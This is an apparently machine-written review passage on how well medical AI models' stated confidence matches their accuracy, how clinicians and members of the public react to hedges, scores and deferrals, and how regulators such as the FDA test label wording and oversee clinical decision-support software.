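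The researchers then recalibrated the models' stated confidence by fitting a curve that converts it into the accuracy observed on questions with known answers. On open-ended questions, this cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.042. The AUROC stayed the same, as it does with any such relabelling.

A curve fitted on ordinary scans, like a dictionary of phrases fitted on routine cases, would still give too high a number for a rare condition that the model almost never gets right.

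More recent models have trouble with photographs patients take of their own skin. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, which rated their confidence from one to five. Among diagnoses given the top rating, 67% of Gemini's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's agreed with the dermatologists', with Claude's rate in between.

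The models' confidence ratings also correlated only weakly with how sure the dermatologists were about the same photographs, at 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that referred patients only when the model's confidence was low would miss many of the cases that dermatologists find doubtful. However, a case that is hard for a dermatologist isn't always hard for a model, so the rates of agreement are stronger evidence than these correlations.

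### When the right answer is missing

Another way to create an unfamiliar case is to remove the right answer from an ordinary exam question. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only acceptable choice.

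| Model | Accuracy, original question | Stated confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, answer removed | Wrong with over 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
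| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, but when the correct answer was no longer among the options, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 50 percentage points. It chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave lower confidence for its wrong answers, and under a fifth of its replies were both wrong and highly confident. A clinician who checked every answer with stated confidence below 80% would be safer with GPT-5, even though it answered more of the questions that had no correct option. The two small open models became more confident when there was no correct option.

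The test is somewhat unfair because the question still contains as much information as before. A model that can identify the right drug but isn't offered it might reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false too and pick the nearest alternative. "None of these" would have been a clearer option. This flaw might partly explain the low abstention rates, but it doesn't justify 97% confidence in a wrong answer.

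The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers treat as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But the models were arguably right to ignore the warnings, because the questions were as complete as before and accuracy hardly changed either.

Some models lower their confidence when the question makes clear that they can't know the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included 50 such questions, for example about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models generally stated a confidence of about 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options. Cases of rare disease lack this clear signal, because their findings can look like those of a common disease.

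### Where stated confidence holds up

On ordinary exam questions, some models' stated confidence is fairly accurate. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from the same Indian question bank, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average ECE of 0.060 and answered 88.6% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 had an average ECE of 0.063 and answered 91.1% correctly. GPT-4o was the worst calibrated, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

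The two best models may be even better calibrated than this suggests, because with only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone produces some gap between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% confidence would typically show a gap of two or three percentage points.

The six models' average expected calibration error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were consistently overconfident. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would trust the models too much in the specialties where they are less well calibrated. Boie and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, and some answers in preventive medicine may be more open to dispute, so the differences don't necessarily reflect how familiar the models are with each specialty.

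A small experiment suggests that a model can be too cautious in general but overconfident in one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) invented 45 cases of older people with memory problems and asked models whether Alzheimer's disease or depression was the more likely cause. Each case appeared with three different prompts.

The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, was right in 93.5% of the cases that had a definite answer, but its average confidence was only 78.4%. It lowered its confidence when information was missing, but not when the evidence conflicted. In cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease and some signs of depression, it was right in four of nine trials (44.4%), with an average confidence of 72.8%.

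Nine trials are too few to establish a blind spot. A model with a true accuracy of 73% would get four or fewer of nine right about 7% of the time by chance, and this was the worst of 12 conditions. The nine trials also covered only three cases, with three prompts each. The pattern is plausible, since a model has the most room to go wrong when the evidence is mixed, but confirming it would take many more cases.

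Nazzal also tested GPT-5.5, which got every case with a definite answer right while stating 78.6% confidence on average. Here the drift was toward underconfidence instead. That is safer than overconfidence, but a doctor who took the number literally would spend time checking correct answers.

Outside medicine, too, the best models can be about as well calibrated as a person. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored 15 models by the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Newer models don't necessarily score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older models.

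Results for models from late 2026 are also mixed. According to *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points on several sets of medical questions. Jev, a model that produces its probabilities directly instead of writing them out, was overconfident by 5.8 to 13.6 points.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on 52 cases. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-6 Sol got about 77% of them right, and its AUROC was 0.872. It gave at least 90% confidence to 23 of its answers, and all 23 were right. The smaller GPT-6 Luna was right on 21 of the 22 answers that passed the same threshold. Selective prediction, which keeps only the answers that pass a confidence threshold, should produce high accuracy like this.

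Even so, 23 right answers out of 23 would not be very surprising if the true error rate were 10%. Rheumatology cases also differ from ultra-rare genetic diseases, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol's confidence would be reliable for the patients Jiang and colleagues studied.

### Other sources of a confidence number

On multiple-choice questions, developers can also measure a model's confidence by its token probability, the probability it assigned to the letter of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared this measure with stated confidence on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, typically stated confidence of 90% or more. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities.

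GPT-4o had the best results on both measures. When its token probability was at its highest level, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% of its other answers. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so it might work less well on new ones.

Token probabilities can fail badly on unfamiliar cases. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the average token probability of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's replies had an AUROC of 0.79 on the less rare diseases and 0.36 on the ultra-rare ones. On the ultra-rare cases, a system using this signal would therefore tend to rank wrong answers above correct ones. One likely reason is that the name of a very rare disease is improbable text, so a correct answer would lower the average. Single-letter answers in a multiple-choice test avoid this problem.

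Token probabilities also did little to reveal the missing answers in the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, except with Llama. Llama's averaged 28% while its stated confidence was 97%, so they would have been a useful warning. GPT-4o's averaged 88%, slightly above its stated confidence. GPT-5's weren't available through OpenAI's interface, an obstacle for any hospital that wants to use them.

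Repeated sampling works with any model. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked four models to answer each of 94 quiz cases 20 times. They compared the confidence stated in the first reply with the share of replies that gave the most common answer.

They also tried a combined score, multiplying each option's share of the replies by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it, and taking the highest result. If a model chose A 12 times out of 20 with an average confidence of 80%, and B 8 times with 90%, A would get 48% and B 36%, so the score would be 48%.

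| Model | AUROC, first statement | AUROC, share of replies | AUROC, combined | ECE, first statement | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.356 |

Repetition helped Gemini a great deal. GPT-5's AUROC rose only a little, and Claude's first stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the combined score. The combined score had the lower calibration error for all four models, partly because multiplying two fractions gives a smaller number, which helps when a model is overconfident. With only 94 cases, most of the differences between methods are uncertain. The researchers also devised the combined score after collecting the data, so it still needs testing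 on other cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were both much worse calibrated on these cases than on the exam questions used by Boie and colleagues. Their ECEs were 0.340 and 0.176, compared with about 0.06 on the exam. Both the prompts and the cases differed, but a hospital that relied on the exam result would have trusted Claude's confidence on ultrasound images far too much.

Repeating a case can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and it is slow. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer an ultrasound case once and 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Han and colleagues found that about ten repetitions were enough for stable results, but for GPT-5 that still took 16 minutes per patient.

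## How clinicians and patients respond to an AI's stated uncertainty

Even an accurate statement of confidence is useful only if it changes what the reader does. A clinician who reads "60% confident" should check the answer more carefully than one who reads "95% confident", and a patient who reads "I'm not sure" should look for another source. Researchers have tested whether readers respond to stated confidence in studies with members of the public, who had no personal stake in the medical questions they answered, and with clinicians, who judged scans and patient records. Results from one group may not hold for the other.

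### Percentages, labels and sentences

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person studied one screenshot of a question and the chatbot's reply, which was either right or wrong. The question was about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong reply about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

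Some people saw the chatbot's confidence labelled as high or low, in one of two designs. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree on this information", together with icons for the sources. One further group saw only the icons, and another saw no indicator.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated high-confidence replies as slightly more accurate (3.77) than low-confidence ones (3.62), and the format made no significant difference. Low-confidence replies averaged well above the middle of the scale, even though "30%", taken literally, means the reply is probably wrong.

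People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it gave percentages than when it gave labels. This doesn't show which format is better, because each group included right and wrong replies with both high and low confidence. A good format would make people trust the right replies more and the wrong ones less.

Format had a far larger effect in the leaflet trials, but there the word or number described how likely a side effect was, which was what people had to estimate. Here it described the reply, which people could also judge by its content. They had no decision to make, and each person saw only one reply.

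In tests by Warren and colleagues, the effect of high or low confidence didn't vary significantly with the topic, so the results don't support their statement that confidence indicators seemed to have less effect on medical replies. People rated the medical replies as less accurate overall, perhaps because those replies always advised them to consult a professional.

In interviews with eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the reply was right, while others took it to be the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from its source. One woman thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. Writing "85% likely to be correct" instead of "85% confident" would rule out some of these readings.

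### Doubt about the whole answer or its parts

A chatbot's reply to a medical question usually makes several claims, and some may be much less reliable than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. They recruited 192 Americans, nearly all of whom had a university degree and none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of written AI answers, four of which were wrong. Participants could also follow links in the answers or search the web.

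One group saw the answer with no sign of uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram that split the answer into separate arguments and scored each one. The last group saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
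| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. People in all four groups agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones, and the displays didn't significantly change that gap.

The shaded words increased agreement with the AI, perhaps because most words in an answer had little shading, which made the whole answer look reliable. The shading also came from token probabilities, which can be low for a correct but rare term, whereas the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The experiment therefore can't show whether the level of detail or the source of the scores caused the increase.

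The diagram led people to check less. Those who saw it clicked a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that was shown no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the diagram instead of outside sources. This didn't measurably reduce their accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking rarely helped. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

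### What "I'm not sure" does

An earlier experiment with the same kind of task gives stronger evidence that hedging can help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups read answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them again wrong. One group saw no hedges. For another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI answers and could search the web.

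| Group | Same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which could have been due to chance. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is only weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

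The people without AI did best, but this is weak evidence about AI in general because this system was wrong half the time. For the same reason, any warning that led people to disagree with it had a good chance of helping. Kim and colleagues added hedges regardless of whether the answers were right, so the experiment measured how people react to hedges, not how much accurate hedges help.

An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The figures are the shares of people who answered correctly.

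| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge therefore cost people 3.0 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 points when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of hedged answers that are right, the net effect in percentage points is

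$$8.4\,(1-p) - 3.0\,p$$

This is zero when $p$ is about 0.74. If people always reacted as they did here, a first-person hedge would do more harm than good on answers that are right more than about three-quarters of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 0.57. Both thresholds are rough because each comes from small groups of answers, but they show why hedges have to appear mostly on answers likely to be wrong.

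First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, 43.6% of people in the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. "I'm not sure" may work partly as a warning about the system, which doesn't help people pick out the doubtful answers.

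### Choice of words and length of answer

Small changes in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases, and the table shows some of the results.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
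| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People relied on "I'm fairly sure" exactly as often as on "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence, so a developer who adds "I'm fairly sure" as a caution might have no effect on users' reliance. The 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is less dependable. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap could be much smaller in a larger sample.

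Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues still agreed with hedged answers, in apparent contrast to the 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". This may be because they had to answer yes or no, so rejecting the AI's answer meant committing to the opposite one. They also read a full explanation with links after the hedge.

A language model's explanations can make people too confident in its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans read language models' answers to general-knowledge questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

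Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between a model's internal confidence and the confidence people infer from its words. They measured internal confidence by token probabilities, which participants never saw, and had the models write explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

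The choice of questions may have exaggerated how much people overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of the questions right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But this doesn't explain the effect of explanation length, so a clinical tool could still undo the benefit of a well-chosen hedge by following it with a long, fluent explanation.

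### Confidence scores in breast imaging

Clinicians might use confidence scores better, since they can judge a case for themselves. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 American professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first on their own and then with suggestions from an AI system that was about 81% accurate. The first ten suggestions had no confidence score, and the later ones gave a percentage for each diagnosis.

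The researchers counted confidence of 90% or more as high and anything lower as low. Compared with suggestions without a score, low-confidence suggestions reduced trust and agreement by a little under 0.2 points each on a five-point scale. Clinicians also took about 50% longer to decide. This looks like sensible caution, but images that are hard for the AI may also be hard for radiologists, who might have taken longer over them even without a score.

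According to the study's summary, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the rise was only 0.1 points and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.169). The claim that high confidence led to overreliance is based on a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy, which the researchers report as significant (p = 0.020).

Those accuracy figures look wrong. For low confidence, the same table gives a much larger drop of 8.7 points but a p-value of 0.675, which would make the drop compatible with chance. An estimate and its p-value together imply how precise the estimate is. The estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time, but for accuracy, one would have to be about 30 times as precise as the other. Swapping either the two accuracy estimates or their p-values makes the precision almost equal, so one pair is probably in the wrong order.

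If the estimates are swapped, high confidence reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, a much more serious effect than the researchers describe. If the p-values are swapped instead, the significant drop in accuracy was on the low-confidence images, which may simply have been harder. Until someone checks the original data, the experiment supports the finding that low scores made clinicians more cautious, but not the claim that high scores made them less accurate.

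Every clinician also saw suggestions without scores before seeing suggestions with them, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

### When the AI withholds its answer

Developers usually estimate the benefit of selective prediction by assuming that clinicians will handle the cases the AI leaves to them as they would without it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

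The clinicians read the records of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and each needs a different treatment. Some patients have more than one. The clinicians judged three cases on their own and then six with an AI system that scored each cause from 0 to 100.

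The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to a version of the system that showed every score, including the wrong ones, or to one that replaced nearly all of the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". They chose which scores to hide by looking at the correct diagnoses, so the experiment shows how clinicians react when scores are hidden, not how well a real system could choose which scores to hide. The AI wasn't necessarily unsure about the hidden scores.

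The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's scores were mostly wrong.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

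Hiding the wrong scores prevented the rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose from 39% to 46%, though this increase was not statistically significant.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read the deferral message as a sign that the condition is absent. Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some evidently still treated it as evidence against the condition.

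The researchers' other explanation is that the visible scores attract attention. Suppose the system gives a breathless patient a score of 85 for heart failure and 20 for COPD, and defers on pneumonia. Heart failure explains the breathlessness, so the clinician may treat it and think less about pneumonia, although the patient could have both. A system that deferred on the whole case would not display a ready explanation.

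The diagnostic results fit either explanation. When the system withheld its scores, clinicians missed more conditions than without AI, but they also made fewer false-positive diagnoses, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. They seem to have become less willing to diagnose a condition, though no worse at telling whether it was present.

But they rated the cases as slightly harder than did clinicians who worked without AI or saw every score. The message may have increased their doubt, and clinicians in doubt may withhold treatment. In acute respiratory failure, that can be the more dangerous error, since delaying antibiotics for a severe infection can be fatal.

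The cases without AI always came first, which also weakens the comparison. Both groups missed about the same share of treatments afterwards, and tiredness could have raised both figures. Tiredness seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the clinicians didn't miss more treatments in the later cases where the AI's scores were mostly right, though the correct scores could have compensated for it.

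### Naming what is missing

Some systems describe what evidence is missing instead of only rating their confidence. ConfiDx, a language model for diagnosis, flags cases that don't meet the diagnostic criteria for a disease. The BODHI framework makes a model ask for missing context and hedge its answer.

Stating what information is missing could reduce the confusion that a bare deferral causes. A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" can't tell whether pneumonia is still possible. If she instead reads "The record has no chest X-ray, so pneumonia can't be confirmed or ruled out," she knows that it is possible and which test to order. This statement also avoids the ambiguity of a percentage because it is about the patient's record, which she can check.

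A patient with early disease can have the condition without yet meeting its formal criteria, so a clinician who read "criteria not met" as "disease unlikely" would make the same mistake as one who took the absence of a warning as reassurance. A model can also be wrong about a patient whose record meets every criterion it checks, if it did not check for the right disease.

People could also rely on a detailed account of an AI's doubt instead of checking its answer. Members of the public tested by Villavicencio and colleagues did this when shown a diagram that broke an answer into arguments. Clinicians may react differently, especially if the system names a test they can order. A fair trial would compare a message that names a test with a plain deferral, and count missed treatments as well as correct diagnoses.

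### Hedging on every answer

Readers might learn to ignore an AI system's hedges if it hedges on every answer. A hedge that never varies doesn't help them tell more certain answers from less certain ones, but the evidence on whether people stop noticing it is indirect.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers found that people adjusted to an AI's confidence signals through repeated experience. They explain this with a model in which people update both their general trust in the system and the weight they give its stated confidence after each answer. If the system always said "I'm not sure", people could still learn how often it was right, but not what a difference in its confidence meant.

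The same finding suggests that readers might learn to correct for a system whose confidence varies but is too high. A reader who often saw "90%" answers turn out wrong could learn to treat them as 70%. But this requires feedback, and a patient may ask about a rash only once, while a doctor who refers someone to a specialist may never hear the diagnosis.

Frequent hedging had a different drawback among the members of the public studied by Kim and colleagues. People who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale) than those who saw no hedges (3.25). One called the system "very non-committal". These people hadn't learned to ignore the hedges within eight questions, but in practice they might have stopped using the tool.

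Their reactions also suggest that constant hedging would be harmful even if people kept paying attention to it. If a system were right 90% of the time and hedged every answer, people would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Based on the figures from the exploratory analysis, this would lower their accuracy by about 2 percentage points with first-person hedges and about 9 with impersonal ones.

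Too little hedging also causes problems. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who learned that a reply was wrong lost more trust in the chatbot if it had expressed high confidence. The researchers suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution, which may protect the system's reputation but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

The closest evidence on clinicians comes from a comparison within the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the system withheld its scores than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used one, it was only 2 points higher. The researchers suggest that experienced users understand AI's weaknesses better, but they didn't test the difference for significance, and the experienced users were also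 older and more often physicians. These users may also have learned to ignore messages from such tools, which did no harm when the message was an uninformative deferral but would if it were an accurate warning.

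## How regulators test wording, and what they ask of clinical AI

Medicines regulators already make companies check how readers respond to wording before a product goes on sale. According to Yang and colleagues, European law first made patient leaflets compulsory and later required companies to consult the kind of patients who would read them. In the United States, a 1999 rule standardised the "Drug Facts" label on medicines sold without a prescription, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on testing whether consumers understand these labels. People who buy these medicines may have no doctor or pharmacist to explain them, so they need to be able to understand the label without help.

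### Twenty readers and a leaflet

In a European user test, about 20 people read a leaflet, and an interviewer asks them to find and explain particular points. In one comparison that Yang and colleagues describe, a point passed if at least 16 of 20 readers got it right. The European Commission's leaflet design passed on 3 of 15 key points, while a version based on information-design principles passed on 8.

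Readers may have more trouble finding information than understanding it. In another study, readers of three leaflets that complied with EU rules found only 75% of the topics they looked for, but they understood about 90% of what they found.

Twenty people are enough to expose a serious fault but too few to show that a leaflet works. If only 70% of all readers would understand a point, it would still pass a 20-person test about one time in four. Even if all 20 people understand it, that result is statistically compatible with only 83% of all readers understanding it.

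Companies also have little freedom to change some wording, even when a user test shows that readers misunderstand it. The European template sets the frequency lines, so if test readers take "common" to mean half of all patients, the company can't simply pick another word.

Testers ask people to find and explain information in a text because asking whether it is easy to understand doesn't reliably show whether they understand it. In an American survey of 3,852 adults who had received a Medication Guide (a leaflet that the FDA requires for some prescription drugs), 87% rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand. When other researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the average comprehension score was 52.7%.

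### The naloxone label

American label comprehension studies can be much larger. FDA wanted naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to be sold without a prescription. Manufacturers said the required consumer studies were a barrier to applying, so the agency wrote a model label and hired contractors to test it, which it had never done before. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports the results.

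In 2018, 710 people read the label at their own pace. They were 430 adults who used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 adults from the general public and 140 teenagers. A third had low literacy. Interviewers asked them to imagine using the product on a friend and to talk through what they would do, then asked them about hypothetical overdoses.

FDA had chosen eight main objectives and set a threshold for each in advance. An objective passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached the threshold, so a sample average just above the threshold wasn't enough. The scores count both "correct" and "acceptable" answers.

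| What readers had to understand | Threshold | All readers (95% confidence interval) | Readers with low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0 to 97.1) | 91.6% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9 to 99.0) | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9 to 92.4) | 81.4% |
| All three steps above | 85% | 81.1% (78.0 to 83.9) | 67.5% |
| Repeat the dose if needed | 85% | 93.8% (91.8 to 95.5) | 86.9% |
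| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8 to 93.1) | 83.1% |
| The product treats opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% (94.9 to 97.7) | 93.2% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% (92.6 to 96.1) | 87.3% |

Six of the eight passed. The instruction to call 911 narrowly failed, and the three-step sequence clearly failed. Of the 69 people who got the 911 step wrong, 25 never mentioned calling. The other 44 would have waited to call or made the call depend on whether the friend woke up. That can be dangerous because naloxone wears off sooner than most opioids, so someone who has woken up can relapse.

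The 81.1% result suggests that people who understand each step can still fail to put the steps together, but the scoring explains part of the result. When the steps were scored separately, 30 people failed the first, 13 the second and 69 the third, so at most 112 people failed any step, but 134 failed the sequence. Seven of those 134 gave the dose before checking the person. At least 15 others passed each step on its own but failed the sequence, presumably because the scorers judged it more strictly.

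Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Almost everyone passed the question about what the product is for, but only 60.1% gave a fully correct answer, and 39.2% did among readers with low literacy.

FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers noted that later in the interview, some people who had failed the 911 step mentioned calling 911. They also argued that many lives could be saved if people gave naloxone and most of them called for help. They advised manufacturers to look for clearer wording but allowed the tested wording if nothing did better. The agency approved two nasal sprays for sale without a prescription in 2023 (Jacobson and Powell, 2025, *Early estimates of awareness and uptake of over-the-counter naloxone*).

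The preset thresholds therefore made the weakest instruction hard to overlook, although they didn't determine the decision. An average over all eight objectives would have been above 90%, which could have hidden that weakness.

### From understanding to behaviour

Participants in the naloxone study had an interviewer's attention and a label printed on a full sheet of paper. Someone using the drug might be reading the package for the first time beside a friend who is barely breathing. One application to sell naloxone without a prescription added a simulated-use study and a review of safety data from 2016 to 2021, according to FDA slides.

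People often do worse when the task is closer to real use. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that people may follow a label less well than their comprehension scores suggest when deciding whether a drug is suitable for them or when taking it. These tasks can require combining several pieces of information, as the naloxone sequence did.

Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 1,397 adults in which two one-page formats improved comprehension compared with a four-page Medication Guide, but did not make participants any better at applying the information to a decision.

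A comprehension test can still reveal a dangerous misunderstanding before anyone is harmed. In a pilot test of a contraceptive pill label with 163 people, comprehension was at least 95% on ten of the 11 main points, but just 89% understood the warning for people who have had a blood clot. That 11% miss rate could matter more than all the other results.

### What US rules ask of clinical AI

A clinical AI developer's legal obligations in the United States depend on whether the tool is legally a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

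To qualify, software must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The last condition covers uncertainty. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients their data came from, and for which groups its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also show relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as a missing test result. This is similar to a message that names a missing X-ray instead of giving a percentage.

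The guidance neither calls for a probability nor prescribes certainty phrases. Its only statement on testing with readers is that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and counts failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of it. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have made this kind of error when the AI did not show its scores.

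The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is, and software that fails any of the conditions remains a device. One of FDA's examples is a program that analyzes a woman's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. FDA would still treat it as a device, because clinicians don't get enough information about its inputs, its validation data or the variables behind each recommendation. Developers who want the exemption therefore have a strong reason to disclose limitations.

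The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise eligible software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it doesn't define the phrase. One developer could take it to mean a probability under 1% and another under 10%. An overconfident model would also assign very low probabilities to the alternatives in many cases where one of them was correct.

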